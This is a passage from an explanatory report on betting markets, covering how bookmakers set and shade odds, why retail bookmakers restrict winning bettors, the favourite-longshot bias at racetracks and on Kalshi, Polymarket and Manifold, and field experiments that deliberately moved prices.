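His definition of a bot also covers any account that averages at least 50 trades per active day or makes 1,000 trades in total, so it may include some people who trade very often. Most of these accounts lost money too. Silverman and colleagues applied the definition to trading since the start of 2025 and found that the bots had made $131 million as a group, mostly through 823 accounts that each earned more than $100,000.

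Some money probably reaches people with good judgement, since Gómez-Cram and colleagues found persistent skill in a small group of Polymarket accounts. But some goes to market makers, who can profit without forecasting the event. Their trading adds no forecast to the price, so the price won't necessarily become more accurate as their share of the money grows.

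## How bookmakers turn bets into odds

In a parimutuel pool or on an exchange, a foolish bet moves the odds unless somebody bets the other way. At a bookmaker, the bet first affects the bookmaker's profit, and the odds change only if the bookmaker moves them in response. A bookmaker that knows the true chances can therefore offer accurate odds even if every customer bets badly. Its competitors largely determine whether it wants to.

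### What competition does to the odds

Whelan (2026), in *Information and Market Structure*, considers a market with many bookmakers, whose customers always take the best odds available. Running costs use up a share μ of stakes, and a bookmaker needs a further share θ as profit to stay in business. For a bet with a chance p of winning and decimal odds of D, new bookmakers enter and offer better odds until

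1 − μ − pD = θ

If m is the margin, μ + θ, this gives the formula D = (1 − m)/p from the start of the report. The average payout, pD, is then 1 − m for every bet, however likely it is to win. With a 5% margin, for example:

| Bet | True chance | Competitive odds | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 80% | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Longshot | 5% | 19 | 0.95 |

Suppose the customers all think the longshot has an 8% chance. They would back it at 15, which would let a bookmaker keep 25% of their stakes. But a rival could offer 16, take all the business and still keep 20%. Bookmakers keep raising their offers until the odds reach 19. The customers' mistake affects how much they bet on the longshot, but not the odds they get, which are strongly efficient.

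### How a low-margin bookmaker learns

The argument assumes that bookmakers know p. In practice they have to estimate it, and those closest to Whelan's competitive ideal do so partly by watching their best customers. These bookmakers, known in the industry as "sharp", charge low margins and take large bets from professional bettors and syndicates.

A sharp bookmaker starts with odds from its own models and accepts only small bets at first, because this is when its odds are most likely to be wrong. It keeps records of how each customer has done. If customers with good records all back the same side, it moves the odds quickly. As the odds settle, it accepts larger bets.

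Suppose the model gives a team a 50% chance, but the true chance is 55%. With a 2% margin, the opening odds are 1.96. A few customers with winning records bet a total of $1,000 and expect to make $78. The bookmaker responds to their bets by cutting the odds to 1.78, the correct figure for a 55% chance with the same margin. If the public then bets $500,000 on the team, the bookmaker expects to keep $10,000. At the old odds, it would have expected to lose $39,000.

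The $78 is in effect a fee for information, which is why Pinnacle, a large sharp bookmaker, has a "winners welcome" policy. Accuracy also matters more when margins are low, since an error of two percentage points can wipe out a 2% margin but not a 10% one.

Whelan argues that ordinary customers' bets can be informative too. If their beliefs are right on average, heavy betting on one side suggests that its odds are too generous. But when customers share a bias, as the fans who bet against altered point spreads did, adjusting the odds in response to their bets makes the odds less accurate. A bookmaker can use records of which customers win to help distinguish information from popularity, whereas a parimutuel pool counts every dollar equally.

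### Why retail bookmakers turn winners away

Retail, or "soft", bookmakers compete more on apps, advertising and special offers than on odds. They often copy sharp bookmakers' prices or buy odds from a supplier, so they have less need to learn from winning customers, who just cost them money.

To find these customers, a bookmaker can compare the odds they took with the closing odds, the last ones before the event starts. Someone who backs a team at 2.10 and sees it close at 1.90 has what bettors call closing line value. Whelan explains in *The Truth about Closing Line Value* that bettors treat this as a sign of skill, because the closing odds should contain all the useful information. Closing line value is also more informative than a short record of wins and losses, since a bettor who wins 55% of even-money bets has about a 13% chance of being behind after 100 of them.

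A memo in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) confirms that operators are more likely to lower betting limits for customers who consistently beat the closing odds and to raise them for customers who do not. Operators in the state had limited an average of 0.64% of accounts, but about 70% of those could stake less than a quarter of the normal maximum. Most limits stayed the same over the following six months, even when the customer's record against the closing odds had changed substantially.

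Restrictions are more common in Britain. Large online operators there had restricted 643,779 of 14.9 million accounts, or about 4.3%, according to SoloAzar's *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK*. Vixio's *News In Brief* (2025) reports that 47% of restricted customers were in profit, compared with 25% of all customers. Since more than half of the restricted customers were not in profit, operators must look at more than past profit.

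Retail bookmakers can offer accurate odds while turning away the best-informed bettors, but only if someone else accepts those bettors' wagers. If every bookmaker excluded winners, retail bookmakers would have no well-informed price to copy, much as in the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox.

### From opening to closing odds

If bookmakers learn from bets, their closing odds should be more accurate than their opening odds. Miller and Rapach (2013), in *An intra-week efficiency analysis of bookie-quoted NFL betting lines in NYC*, compared three successive point spreads on professional football games. One person set the first spread at the beginning of the week. Bets from a group of eight to ten people shaped the second, on Tuesday, and the wider public's bets shaped the third, at kick-off. Miller and Rapach tested whether one spread contained information that another lacked, and found that the spreads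 became more informative during the week. Some of this improvement may have come from news, such as injury reports, that reached both bookmakers and bettors.

Odds sometimes become less accurate as a game approaches. *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook* tracked the odds at four bookmakers on 3,681 baseball games. The odds were mostly reliable, but simple betting strategies would have made a significant profit. For daytime weekend games, the odds at the start of the game were significantly less accurate than those 90 minutes earlier. One possible reason is that casual bettors are most active just before weekend games and bookmakers let those bets move the odds.

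Errors in the odds can also last until betting closes. In *An Examination of the Money Line Market for National Football League Games*, Tuttle, Pion and Bumpass found inefficiencies in both the opening and the closing odds on which team would win, in games from 2007 to 2016. Bets on favourites did worse than bets on longshots, the reverse of the usual bias.

Dmochowski (2026), in *The Profit-Bias Identity in Sports Betting*, examined whether odds follow the public's money, using hourly baseball data from the American bookmaker DraftKings. When the home team's implied probability rose by one percentage point, its share of the money fell by about 0.2 points over the next few hours. When its share of the money rose, the odds did not detectably change over the next 12 hours. These results are what we would expect if customers' errors affected profit and not prices. However, the data combine all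 customers and smooth their bets over three hours, so a quick response to a few skilled bettors could easily go unnoticed.

### Levitt's test of the balanced book

According to a popular theory, bookmakers try to attract equal money to both sides. If two customers each stake $110 to win $100, one on each team, the bookmaker collects $220, pays the winner $210 and keeps $10, whichever team wins. The bookmaker doesn't need an opinion about the game. But if all bookmakers worked this way, biases shared by bettors would distort the odds, because bookmakers would have to make the popular team a worse bet until enough people switched sides.

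*Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?* (Levitt, 2004) tests this theory with data on individual bets. The working-paper version, *How Do Markets Function?* (Levitt, 2002), describes a contest at an online bookmaker during the 2001–02 professional football season. Each of the 285 entrants paid $250 and picked five games a week against the point spread. The entrant with the most correct picks won $42,750. In total, the entrants made 19,770 bets on 242 games.

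The bets were lopsided. In the median game, almost two-thirds were on the same team. If people had chosen at random, nearly two-thirds of games would have had a split of 55–45 or closer, but only 20% did. Favourites attracted 60.6% of the bets overall, and 68.2% when they were the visiting team. Facts known before the game, such as which teams were playing and where, explained almost half of the variation in the favourite's share. The bookmaker could therefore have moved the spreads to even out the bets, but did not.

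Levitt's explanation is that unbalanced bets can be more profitable. If f is the share of money on the favourite and p is its chance of beating the spread, his formula for the bookmaker's expected profit on each $110 staked can be written as

$5 + $420 × (f − ½) × (½ − p)

If the spread is accurate, the bookmaker expects to make $5 whichever side customers prefer. It expects to make more only if customers prefer the favourite and the spread makes the favourite a slightly bad bet. Moving the odds against the side that customers prefer is called shading. If 60% of the money is on a favourite with a 48% chance of covering the spread, the expected profit is $5.84.

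Shading too far reduces the profit because some customers switch to the underdog, which is now the better bet. Once the money is evenly divided, the profit is back to $5. If the favourite's chance falls below 47.6%, anyone can make money on average by backing the underdog.

Actual results fit this account. Over 21 seasons and 4,793 games, favourites beat the spread 48.2% of the time. Levitt weighted the win rates of home and visiting favourites and underdogs by the share of bets on each, and calculated that bettors should win 49.45% of their bets. The bookmaker would then make $6.16 per $110 staked, 23% more than the $5 it would make if bettors won half their bets. It would bear more risk on each game, but Levitt estimated that a bookmaker in a similar position would have a losing season less than once in a hundred years.

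The 23% is an estimate of what a bookmaker could expect, not a measured profit. The contestants' picks actually won 50.1% of the time. If they had been ordinary bets, the bookmaker would have made $4.79 per $110 staked, slightly less than with balanced stakes. Levitt's calculation assumes that within a group such as home favourites, the teams that attracted more bets were no more likely to win. The contestants may have known something about individual games, but Levitt found only weak, statistically insignificant evidence that they did. Dmochowski removes the assumption and shows that profit depends only on Q, the share of money staked on the losing side. On the same terms, the profit is $210 × Q − $100 per $110 staked.

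Levitt also found no evidence that some contestants were better than others. Their results looked like coin tosses, and early-season success did not predict later success. But each contestant made at most 85 picks, so luck alone would give individual success rates a standard deviation of more than five percentage points. A few bettors with a true success rate of 55% could easily have gone unnoticed. Many losing contestants also dropped out, which made differences in skill harder to detect.

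### Evidence from real stakes

Paul and Weinbach, in *Does Sportsbook.com Set Pointspreads to Maximize Profits?*, objected that the contestants had paid a fixed fee and risked no further money on each pick. They repeated the test with the percentage of money that a real bookmaker took on each team in the 2006–07 season. Those stakes were also unbalanced, with 3-point home favourites attracting about 56% of the money on average and 3-point visiting favourites more than 72%.

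In the 103 games where at least 70% of the money was on the favourite, the underdog beat the spread 66 times, or 64%. Someone betting $110 on each of these underdogs would have made $2,530. But this result comes from one season, and Paul and Weinbach note that bets on home underdogs had lost heavily the season before.

Other tests also indicate that bookmakers don't balance stakes, but the results are mixed on whether bookmakers shade the odds. In *The Financial Consequences of Unbalanced Betting on NFL Games*, Humphreys simulated bookmakers' profits using actual betting volumes from 2005 to 2008 and found that they could earn more from unbalanced betting than from balanced betting. In basketball, however, Paul and Weinbach (2008) found that most of the money was on favourites, yet betting against the public won no more often than it would in an efficient market.

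Bookmakers' own statements and records also contradict the balanced-book theory. Whelan's *The Balanced Book Myth* quotes Jay Kornegay, a veteran Las Vegas bookmaker, calling the theory "a little urban legend". It also describes Koleman Strumpf's study of records that prosecutors in Brooklyn obtained from illegal bookmakers. One large operation took about $500,000 of bets a day and often won or lost $100,000.

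Dmochowski tested for shading using data from 1,139 baseball games in the summer of 2026. The favourite's share of the money was 24 to 30 percentage points higher than its implied probability. DraftKings could have exploited this preference, but Dmochowski detected no shading. The bookmaker's estimated profit was 5.2% of stakes, close to the 4.4% it would have earned from balanced stakes.

The estimate is too imprecise to refute Levitt, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 9.4%. Dmochowski calculates that each percentage point of shading would add about 1.35% of stakes to the profit. Shading of 1.8 points, the amount implied by Levitt's 21 seasons of data, would bring the profit to about 6.8%, well inside the interval. The estimate rules out only shading of more than 3.7 points in the direction of the public's preference.

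### When a bookmaker prefers biased odds

Levitt's bookmaker profits from customers' preference for favourites, but market power can produce biased odds even if customers are right on average. Hegarty and Whelan (2026) show in *Market structure and prices in online betting markets* that when people disagree about the chances, demand for bets on longshots is less sensitive to the odds. A bookmaker with little competition can therefore charge a higher margin on longshots.

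Suppose a favourite has an 80% chance of winning, and customers' estimates are spread evenly from 70% to 90%. Their estimates for the longshot then run from 10% to 30%. Each customer bets one unit if they expect to profit. A bookmaker with no competitors maximises its profit with these odds:

| Bet | Competitive odds with a 5% margin | Monopolist's odds | Customers' average loss at the monopolist's odds |
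|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 1.19 | 1.18 | 5.7% |
| Longshot | 4.75 | 4.08 | 18.4% |

If the monopolist improves both odds by 10%, the chance at which the favourite becomes worth backing falls from 85% to 77%, which attracts another 39% of the potential customers. For the longshot it falls only from 24.5% to 22.3%, which attracts another 11%. Better odds therefore bring in many more bets on the favourite, but on the longshot they mostly reward people who would have bet anyway.

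Retail bookmakers have competitors, but Whelan reports that the median bettor has only two active accounts, so many customers hardly compare odds. Football odds on a home win, a draw or an away win are biased, while Asian handicap odds on the same matches are efficient. Differences in competition may help explain this, since low-margin bookmakers take most of the handicap bets. But a handicap also brings the two sides' chances closer together, which leaves less room for this kind of bias.

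The risk of losing money to skilled bettors limits how far bookmakers can bias their odds. In the 21 seasons Levitt studied, underdogs beat the spread 51.8% of the time, just short of the 52.4% needed to break even. *Market efficiency and the Greek fixed-odds betting market* (2021) found a similar result for the operator OPAP, whose football odds had a favourite-longshot bias that bettors could not profit from.

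The limit is not strict, however. Visiting favourites beat the spread only 46.7% of the time, so a bettor who always backed the home underdog would have made about 1.8% per dollar staked. With about 71 such games a season, this bettor would still expect to lose money in more than four seasons out of ten. Paul and Weinbach suggest that few people have the money and patience for this, and that bookmakers can cap or refuse bets from those who do. A bookmaker that restricts winning bettors can therefore leave larger errors in its odds than one that must accept every bet.

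A bookmaker that knows its customers well can also profit from their biases without changing the odds it offers everyone else. In *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*, Strumpf found that illegal bookmakers' odds closely followed those in the distant legal market, but larger operations adjusted them to individual customers' betting habits. Some New Yorkers always bet on the Yankees, and their bookmakers gave them substantially worse odds than other customers got.

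## Which errors reach the odds

The Yankees fans' loyalty cost them money but didn't change anyone else's odds. Other mistakes change the odds for everyone, and some have lasted for decades.

Informed bettors remove an error by betting against it, so its survival depends on what that costs and how much money they have. Suppose a crowd of Kelly bettors with total wealth W overestimates an event's chance by b percentage points. Informed Kelly bettors with total wealth V know the true chance, but each contract costs them c cents in fees and other expenses. They have no reason to bet once the price is within c cents of the truth, so they bet roughly as if the true chance were c points higher than it is. Since the price is the average belief weighted by wealth,

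remaining error ≈ (bW + cV) / (W + V)

as long as b is larger than c. Otherwise the informed bettors stay out and the whole error remains. If the crowd's estimate is 5 points too high, the remaining error in percentage points is:

| Wealth of informed bettors | No trading costs | Costs of 2 cents per contract |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| W | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 4W | 1 | 2.6 |
| 9W | 0.5 | 2.3 |

An error that the crowd shares can therefore survive if it is too small to repay the cost of betting against it, or if informed bettors stake too little against it. Independent errors that cancel make b zero. The profit from betting against an error must also justify the time and effort, which is less likely for someone who can stake only a little.

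### Longshots at the racetrack

The favourite-longshot bias is the best-documented error of this kind. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) measured it in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, using 6.4 million horse starts in American races from 1992 to 2001.

| Bet | Average return |
|---|---|
| The favourite in every race | −5.5% |
| Horses between 4/1 and 9/1 | about −18% |
| Horses chosen at random | −23% |
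| Horses at 100/1 or longer | −61% |

The pattern was similar in Australia and Britain, and in American studies going back to Griffith's in 1949. Races in Hong Kong and Japan are among the few exceptions.

The odds overstate a longshot's chance of winning by a large proportion but by few percentage points. If a bet at 100/1 loses 61% on average, the horse wins about 0.39% of the time. With a takeout of 18%, its implied probability is 0.81%, which is more than twice its true chance but only 0.4 points too high. Betting against this horse would mean backing all the others, which would earn about 0.4% before the takeout and lose money after it.

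Bets on favourites lose money on average, though less than bets on longshots. Thaler and Ziemba had suggested that extreme favourites might be profitable, but Snowberg and Wolfers found no sign of this in any of their data. They think the bias persists because it is too small for bettors who judge the chances correctly to profit from it.

### A taste for risk or a misjudged chance?

Bettors might accept poor returns on longshots because they enjoy risk or because they overestimate small chances. Either explanation can be made to fit any pattern of returns on bets to win. To tell the explanations apart, Snowberg and Wolfers looked at bets on combinations of horses.

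An exacta is a bet on which horses will finish first and second, in that order. Suppose there is no takeout, and bettors accept the correct odds of 9/1 on a 10% chance, but only 60/1 on a 1% chance, which should pay 99/1. One horse has a 10% chance of winning, and if it wins, another has a 10% chance of coming second, so the exacta on the two has a 1% chance. If bettors accept 60/1 on a single horse because they enjoy the risk, they should also accept it on an exacta that is just as risky. But if they misjudge small chances and think about the exacta one step at a time, they see two 10% chances, which they judge correctly, and the exacta will pay 99/1.

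Snowberg and Wolfers used the odds on winners to fit both explanations, then predicted the prices of combination bets:

| Bet | Number of bets | Average error, taste for risk | Average error, misjudged chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% |
| Quinella (first two, either order) | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% |
| Trifecta (first three, in order) | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% |

The assumption that bettors misjudge chances explained all three kinds of bet better than the assumption that they like risk. In another test, Snowberg and Wolfers used exacta and quinella odds to infer which of the top two finishers was more likely to have won. Predictions that assumed misjudged chances were positively related to the results, while those that assumed a taste for risk were negatively related.

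The test depends on bettors judging an exacta's chance one step at a time. If they judged it as a whole, misjudgement and a taste for risk would predict the same odds. Errors of 28% to 57% are also large enough that other causes could be at work.

### How disagreement can produce the bias

Other possible causes, described in earlier sections, include private signals that the odds combine badly, limited budgets and bookmakers' market power. In *Does Belief Heterogeneity Explain Asset Prices*, Gandhi and Serrano-Padial (2012) argue that disagreement among bettors is enough, even if bettors are risk neutral and most of them judge the chances well. They fitted a model of this kind to racing data and estimated that about 70% of bettors had almost exactly correct beliefs and the rest had widely scattered ones.

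A few bettors can distort a longshot's odds. Suppose 1,000 people each bet $10 on a race in which one horse has a 0.4% chance of winning. Its odds would be accurate if it attracted $40. If ten people bet on it, it attracts $100 and its implied probability is 1%. Other bettors' mistakes cannot offset this, because nobody can think the horse's chance is below zero or bet less than nothing on it. So even when people's errors about a longshot are scattered, the resulting bets tend to make its implied probability too high. The accurate majority could correct the odds only by betting far more on the other horses, for almost no gain.

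Gandhi and Serrano-Padial tested their explanation by comparing maiden races with other races at the same track on the same day. Horses in maiden races have no racing history, so bettors have less information and should disagree more. The bias was much stronger in these races. In the model, the proportions of accurate and inaccurate bettors were the same in both kinds of race, but beliefs were more widely scattered in maiden races. A taste for risk doesn't easily explain the difference, because it is hard to see why that taste would change from one race to the next.

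Their model also explained the odds substantially better than a taste for risk or the main theory of misjudged chances did. Snowberg and Wolfers, however, think their results from combination bets are also evidence against disagreement, if bettors judge each combination as a single gamble. The two studies use different evidence, and both causes could be at work.

Bettors can also pick up the same error from a common source. American tracks publish "morning-line" odds, which are supposed to predict the final odds. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) shows that the bias can arise just because some bettors believe the morning-line odds.

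Other bettors may be able to exploit the error more cheaply than the public can. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) points out that people who bet through websites and other off-track outlets get part of their stakes back, win or lose. Many are thought to use algorithms, and they tend to bet just before the race, when the odds are most informative. A 10% rebate, for example, would turn an average 5.5% loss on favourites into a 4.5% profit. The track can also gain from the error, because it takes a share of the bets that informed people place to exploit it.

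### Posting odds and accepting them

On a betting exchange, people can bet against a longshot directly and the costs are much lower, so the bias should be smaller. Whelan (2025), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, studied more than 200,000 football matches on Betfair, where the commission is typically 2% of winnings. The data included all available offers at every second, so Whelan could infer who had posted the odds for each bet and who had accepted them.

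In Whelan's model, bettors disagree about a team's chances but are right on average. People with the strongest opinions accept the odds on offer, to be sure of getting a bet. Those with milder opinions ask for better odds and risk finding nobody to bet with.

When bettors overpay by one percentage point of probability, they lose a much larger share of their stake on a longshot than on an even chance. A bettor who pays 51 cents for a 50% chance at $1 loses 2% on average, while one who pays 6 cents for a 5% chance at $1 loses 17%.

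Bets placed before kick-off or early in the match fitted this account. People who accepted odds lost most on longshots, and those who posted them roughly broke even on most bets, but the average odds were unbiased. Bettors' returns can therefore show a favourite-longshot pattern even when the market's forecast is correct.

Later in matches, the forecast implied by the odds was itself wrong. Bets on longshots lost money even for people who had posted the odds, and accepting odds on favourites became profitable. Whelan suggests that bettors overestimate the chance of a late comeback. Betting against this error earned enough to cover the costs, so informed bettors must have staked too little to correct it, perhaps because only minutes were left to bet.

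Kalshi's prices were less accurate on longshots. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, examined 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events, from Kalshi's opening in 2021 to April 2025. They recorded the last price before each contract closed and, where possible, prices at 24-hour intervals over the previous ten days. Contracts costing 10 cents or less lost more than 60% on average, while those above 70 cents made small profits after fees.

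The average return across all prices was about −20%, even though one trader's loss is another's gain, because this average counts every price equally, however much money was at stake. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyer loses 40% on average, while the person who pays 95 cents for the other side gains 2%. Those two returns average −19%, although no money has left the market.

On the same measure, people who accepted prices lost 31.5% after fees, while those who posted them lost 9.6%. People who accepted prices bought 56% of the contracts at 10 cents or less. People who posted prices and bought at 50 cents or more made 2.6%. The Roosevelt Institute's estimate of ordinary users' losses on Kalshi covers people who accept prices.

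Both groups lost money on cheap contracts, which Whelan's model of disagreement could not explain by itself. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the pattern by adding to it a small tendency to overestimate low probabilities, a shared bias like the one Snowberg and Wolfers propose.

### Why larger markets do not remove it

The Kalshi bias was slightly larger than the fees. Bürgi and colleagues' regression gives the average profit on a "yes" contract, before fees, as

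profit in cents ≈ 0.034 × price in cents − 1.74

At 95 cents, the buyer gains about 1.5 cents on average. Kalshi's fee for accepting that price was about 0.33 cents, which leaves a profit of about 1.2%. It charged no fee for posting prices at the time. But the median contract attracted only about $9,000, and a $500 bet at this rate of profit would make $6. A larger bet might have moved the price.

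Small profits don't seem to fully explain the bias, because it hardly fades in the busiest markets, where people can stake more. The regression slope, which would be zero if there were no bias, was 0.045 for the fifth of contracts with the least trading and 0.032 for the fifth with the most. The slope also fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in early 2025, so the bias may be weakening.

The slope for politics was only 0.022, although Le found that Kalshi's prices were more biased for politics than for any other subject. The slope estimate is too imprecise to contradict Le's finding. The studies also cover different periods, and Le used every trade rather than one price a day.

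Heavy trading may not make odds more accurate. In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, Tetlock (2008) examined TradeSports, an exchange that mostly offered bets on sports and financial markets. It charged at most 8 cents to buy and later sell a contract that paid $10, so correcting an error of one percentage point, worth 10 cents, could cover the fee. Yet prices were no better calibrated in markets where people could trade large amounts cheaply, and they separated likely from unlikely events less well.

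Tetlock found that the limit orders waiting in these markets tended to be offers to buy longshots and sell favourites. Suppose a contract worth 7 cents trades at 10, and there are orders waiting to buy it at 10, 9 and 8. An informed trader has to fill all of them before the price reaches 7. Many waiting orders make trading easy, but they can also keep a price wrong.

People who posted odds on TradeSports therefore helped to sustain the bias, whereas on Kalshi and Betfair, people who posted odds generally did better than those who accepted them.

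### Who pays for longshots on Polymarket

Researchers can follow accounts in Polymarket's records to see whether the same people keep buying longshots. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) used the 588 million trades that Akey and colleagues assembled. They calculated what each purchase would have earned, before fees, if the buyer had held the contract until the result was known.

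The size of the bias, and even its direction, depended on how they averaged the purchases:

| What counts equally | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Every contract | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Every event | +4.1% | positive |

An event here can include many contracts. The 2024 presidential election, for example, had one for each candidate. Events with many contracts dominated an average that counted every contract equally, and these events tended to have worse returns on longshots.

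Suppose one event has 20 longshot contracts that each lose 20%, and ten other events each have one longshot contract that gains 10%. The average return is then −10% per contract but +7% per event. The events that attracted the most spending on longshots also had worse returns, which explains the large loss per dollar. That loss is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

The bias was clearest in politics and cryptocurrency. It did not appear in sport, where longshots made money whether the average return gave equal weight to each dollar or to each contract. One reason may be that sports bettors can compare prices with bookmakers' odds.

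Some accounts habitually bought longshots. The 10% of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy them made 26.6% of the next month's purchases below 10 cents. But they lost about as much per dollar spent as other longshot buyers. Accounts that habitually bought favourites did worse than other buyers of favourites.

Longshot buyers lost money at every level of experience, whether they posted prices or accepted them, and in markets without fees, so neither inexperience nor fees fully explains the losses. Apart from any fees, betting against a longshot at 5 cents ties up 95 cents until the event is settled. If the longshot's true chance is 2% and the result is a year away, the expected return is 3.2%, less than a savings account paying 4%.

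Polymarket lowers the cost of tying up money in some events by letting traders use the same money as collateral for bets against several outcomes, only one of which can happen. Longshot buyers lost at least as much in those events, so this cost is unlikely to be the main explanation either.

### Too much faith in other people's plans

A shared error can also come from missing information. On Manifold, where people bet play money called mana, users often open markets on their own plans, such as whether they will go to the gym three times that week. *Crowds Believe in You* compares 6,150 of these "Will I ...?" markets with markets on events outside anyone's own life.

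| | Personal markets | External markets |
|---|---|---|
| Average final price | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| Share that resolved "yes" | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Median number of other bettors | 9 | 12 |
| Median purchases by other bettors | 383 mana | 1,542 mana |

Prices were 4.4 percentage points too high in personal markets and 0.9 points too high in external ones. Some of the difference arises because personal markets more often ended at mid-range prices. The difference was 2.2 points among markets at the same price, and 1.9 points between personal and external markets created by the same people.

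The result is surprising because psychologists have found that people are usually less optimistic about other people's plans than about their own. Here, the excess optimism came from the observers. Markets nearly always opened at the default price of 50%, which was not too optimistic. The excess optimism appeared within a day, even if the person whose plan it was never traded. On that first day, observers pushed prices on external events down towards the rate at which such events usually happen, but hardly moved prices on personal goals.

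Prices may have been too high because observers wanted the person to succeed, or because they had little to go on except the stated plan. Both explanations fit the finding that prices were not too high when the question named something the person would not want, such as falling ill. People who had interacted with the person before picked the winning side no more often than strangers did. This suggests that knowing someone on the site gave bettors little useful information about whether that person would keep to a plan.

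The person's own orders accounted for 38% of the eventual movement towards the right answer, compared with 9% for the creators of external markets. Most of this correction came late, and until then few people who knew better were betting against the error.

They also had little to gain. Buying one "no" contract in every personal market at its final price would have earned a large return, about 9%. But 100 mana cost $1 in early 2024 (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*), so all the purchases by other bettors in a typical personal market were worth less than $4.

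Correcting every price by the average error would not help much either. A correction based on earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, mainly because prices did not separate the people who would succeed from those who would fail.

### Adding an error on purpose

In all these cases, researchers had to infer the error from results. In an experiment, they can create an error of known size and see whether other bettors remove it. For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and later cancelled them. He paired each horse he bet on with another at similar odds to estimate how the odds would have moved without his bet.

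The bets visibly changed the odds and attracted slightly more money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. An earlier version of the paper, Camerer (1996), concluded that bettors had not mistaken the bets for information. The published version more cautiously suggests that some bettors did and others did not, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out.

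This is weaker evidence of correction than it appears, because Camerer removed the error himself. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, he cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and their effect was gone within about 20. The experiment shows that a large bet did not start a lasting rush of imitators. It doesn't show whether others would have corrected the odds if he had left his money in the pool.

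Rasooly and Rozzi left their bets in place. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. They bet enough to raise the price by 5 percentage points in one group and lower it by 5 in another, and left the third alone. Since chance decided which prices rose, the gap between the first two groups measures how much of the error remained:

| Time after the bets | Gap between raised and lowered prices | Share of the error removed |
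|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The 60-day figure includes 46 markets that had already closed, where the bets could no longer affect the price. Without them, the gap was 5.9 points.

Recovery was faster in some markets than in others. The next table shows how much of the error had gone after a week:

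| Type of market | Error removed | Error removed in other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on the forecasting site Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median volume of trading | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading was statistically significant at the 5% level. These characteristics were not assigned at random, so they may not have caused the differences, but Rasooly and Rozzi's model does predict this pattern. A larger group of traders has more money to bet against the error, and an outside forecast gives traders a reason not to trust the new price.

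When bettors trust the price, one person's error can become an error that many people share. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated 11 traders with logarithmic utility, whose beliefs ranged from 0% to 100%. After a purchase raised the price from 50% to 55%, these traders removed only about 40% of the error, because they had limited wealth and were unwilling to take the larger risks needed to remove the rest. When traders adopted the market price as their own belief, they removed none of the error.

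In the real markets, correcting the error also paid very little. The study excluded any market where moving the price would have cost more than 200 mana. In a market that started at 50%, a trader who reversed a 200-mana purchase could expect to make about 10 mana, or ten cents. Few people were watching the markets, which had averaged only about 25 mana of trading in the previous day.

Real money made no obvious difference. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, moving prices by 4 points. Prices again recovered only partly over the next six days. Among markets with some trading in the day before the bet, traders removed 43% of the error in the redeemable-currency markets and 51% in the original experiment. These markets were also small, as the average bet cost less than $16.

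Racetrack bettors may also be harder to mislead than people betting on politics or technology. They see many similar races and may broadly agree on what the odds should be. The simulated traders removed more of the error when their beliefs were closer together.

A much larger shift might look suspicious and disappear sooner. Rasooly and Rozzi expect that a 4-point shift would last longer in a very large market than in a small one, because it would take more money to reverse and might look more like informed betting. Decker found that windfall bets on Polymarket left prices unchanged, even in the short run, which suggests that larger markets can absorb uninformed money. But those bets may have been too small to move a price by 4 points.
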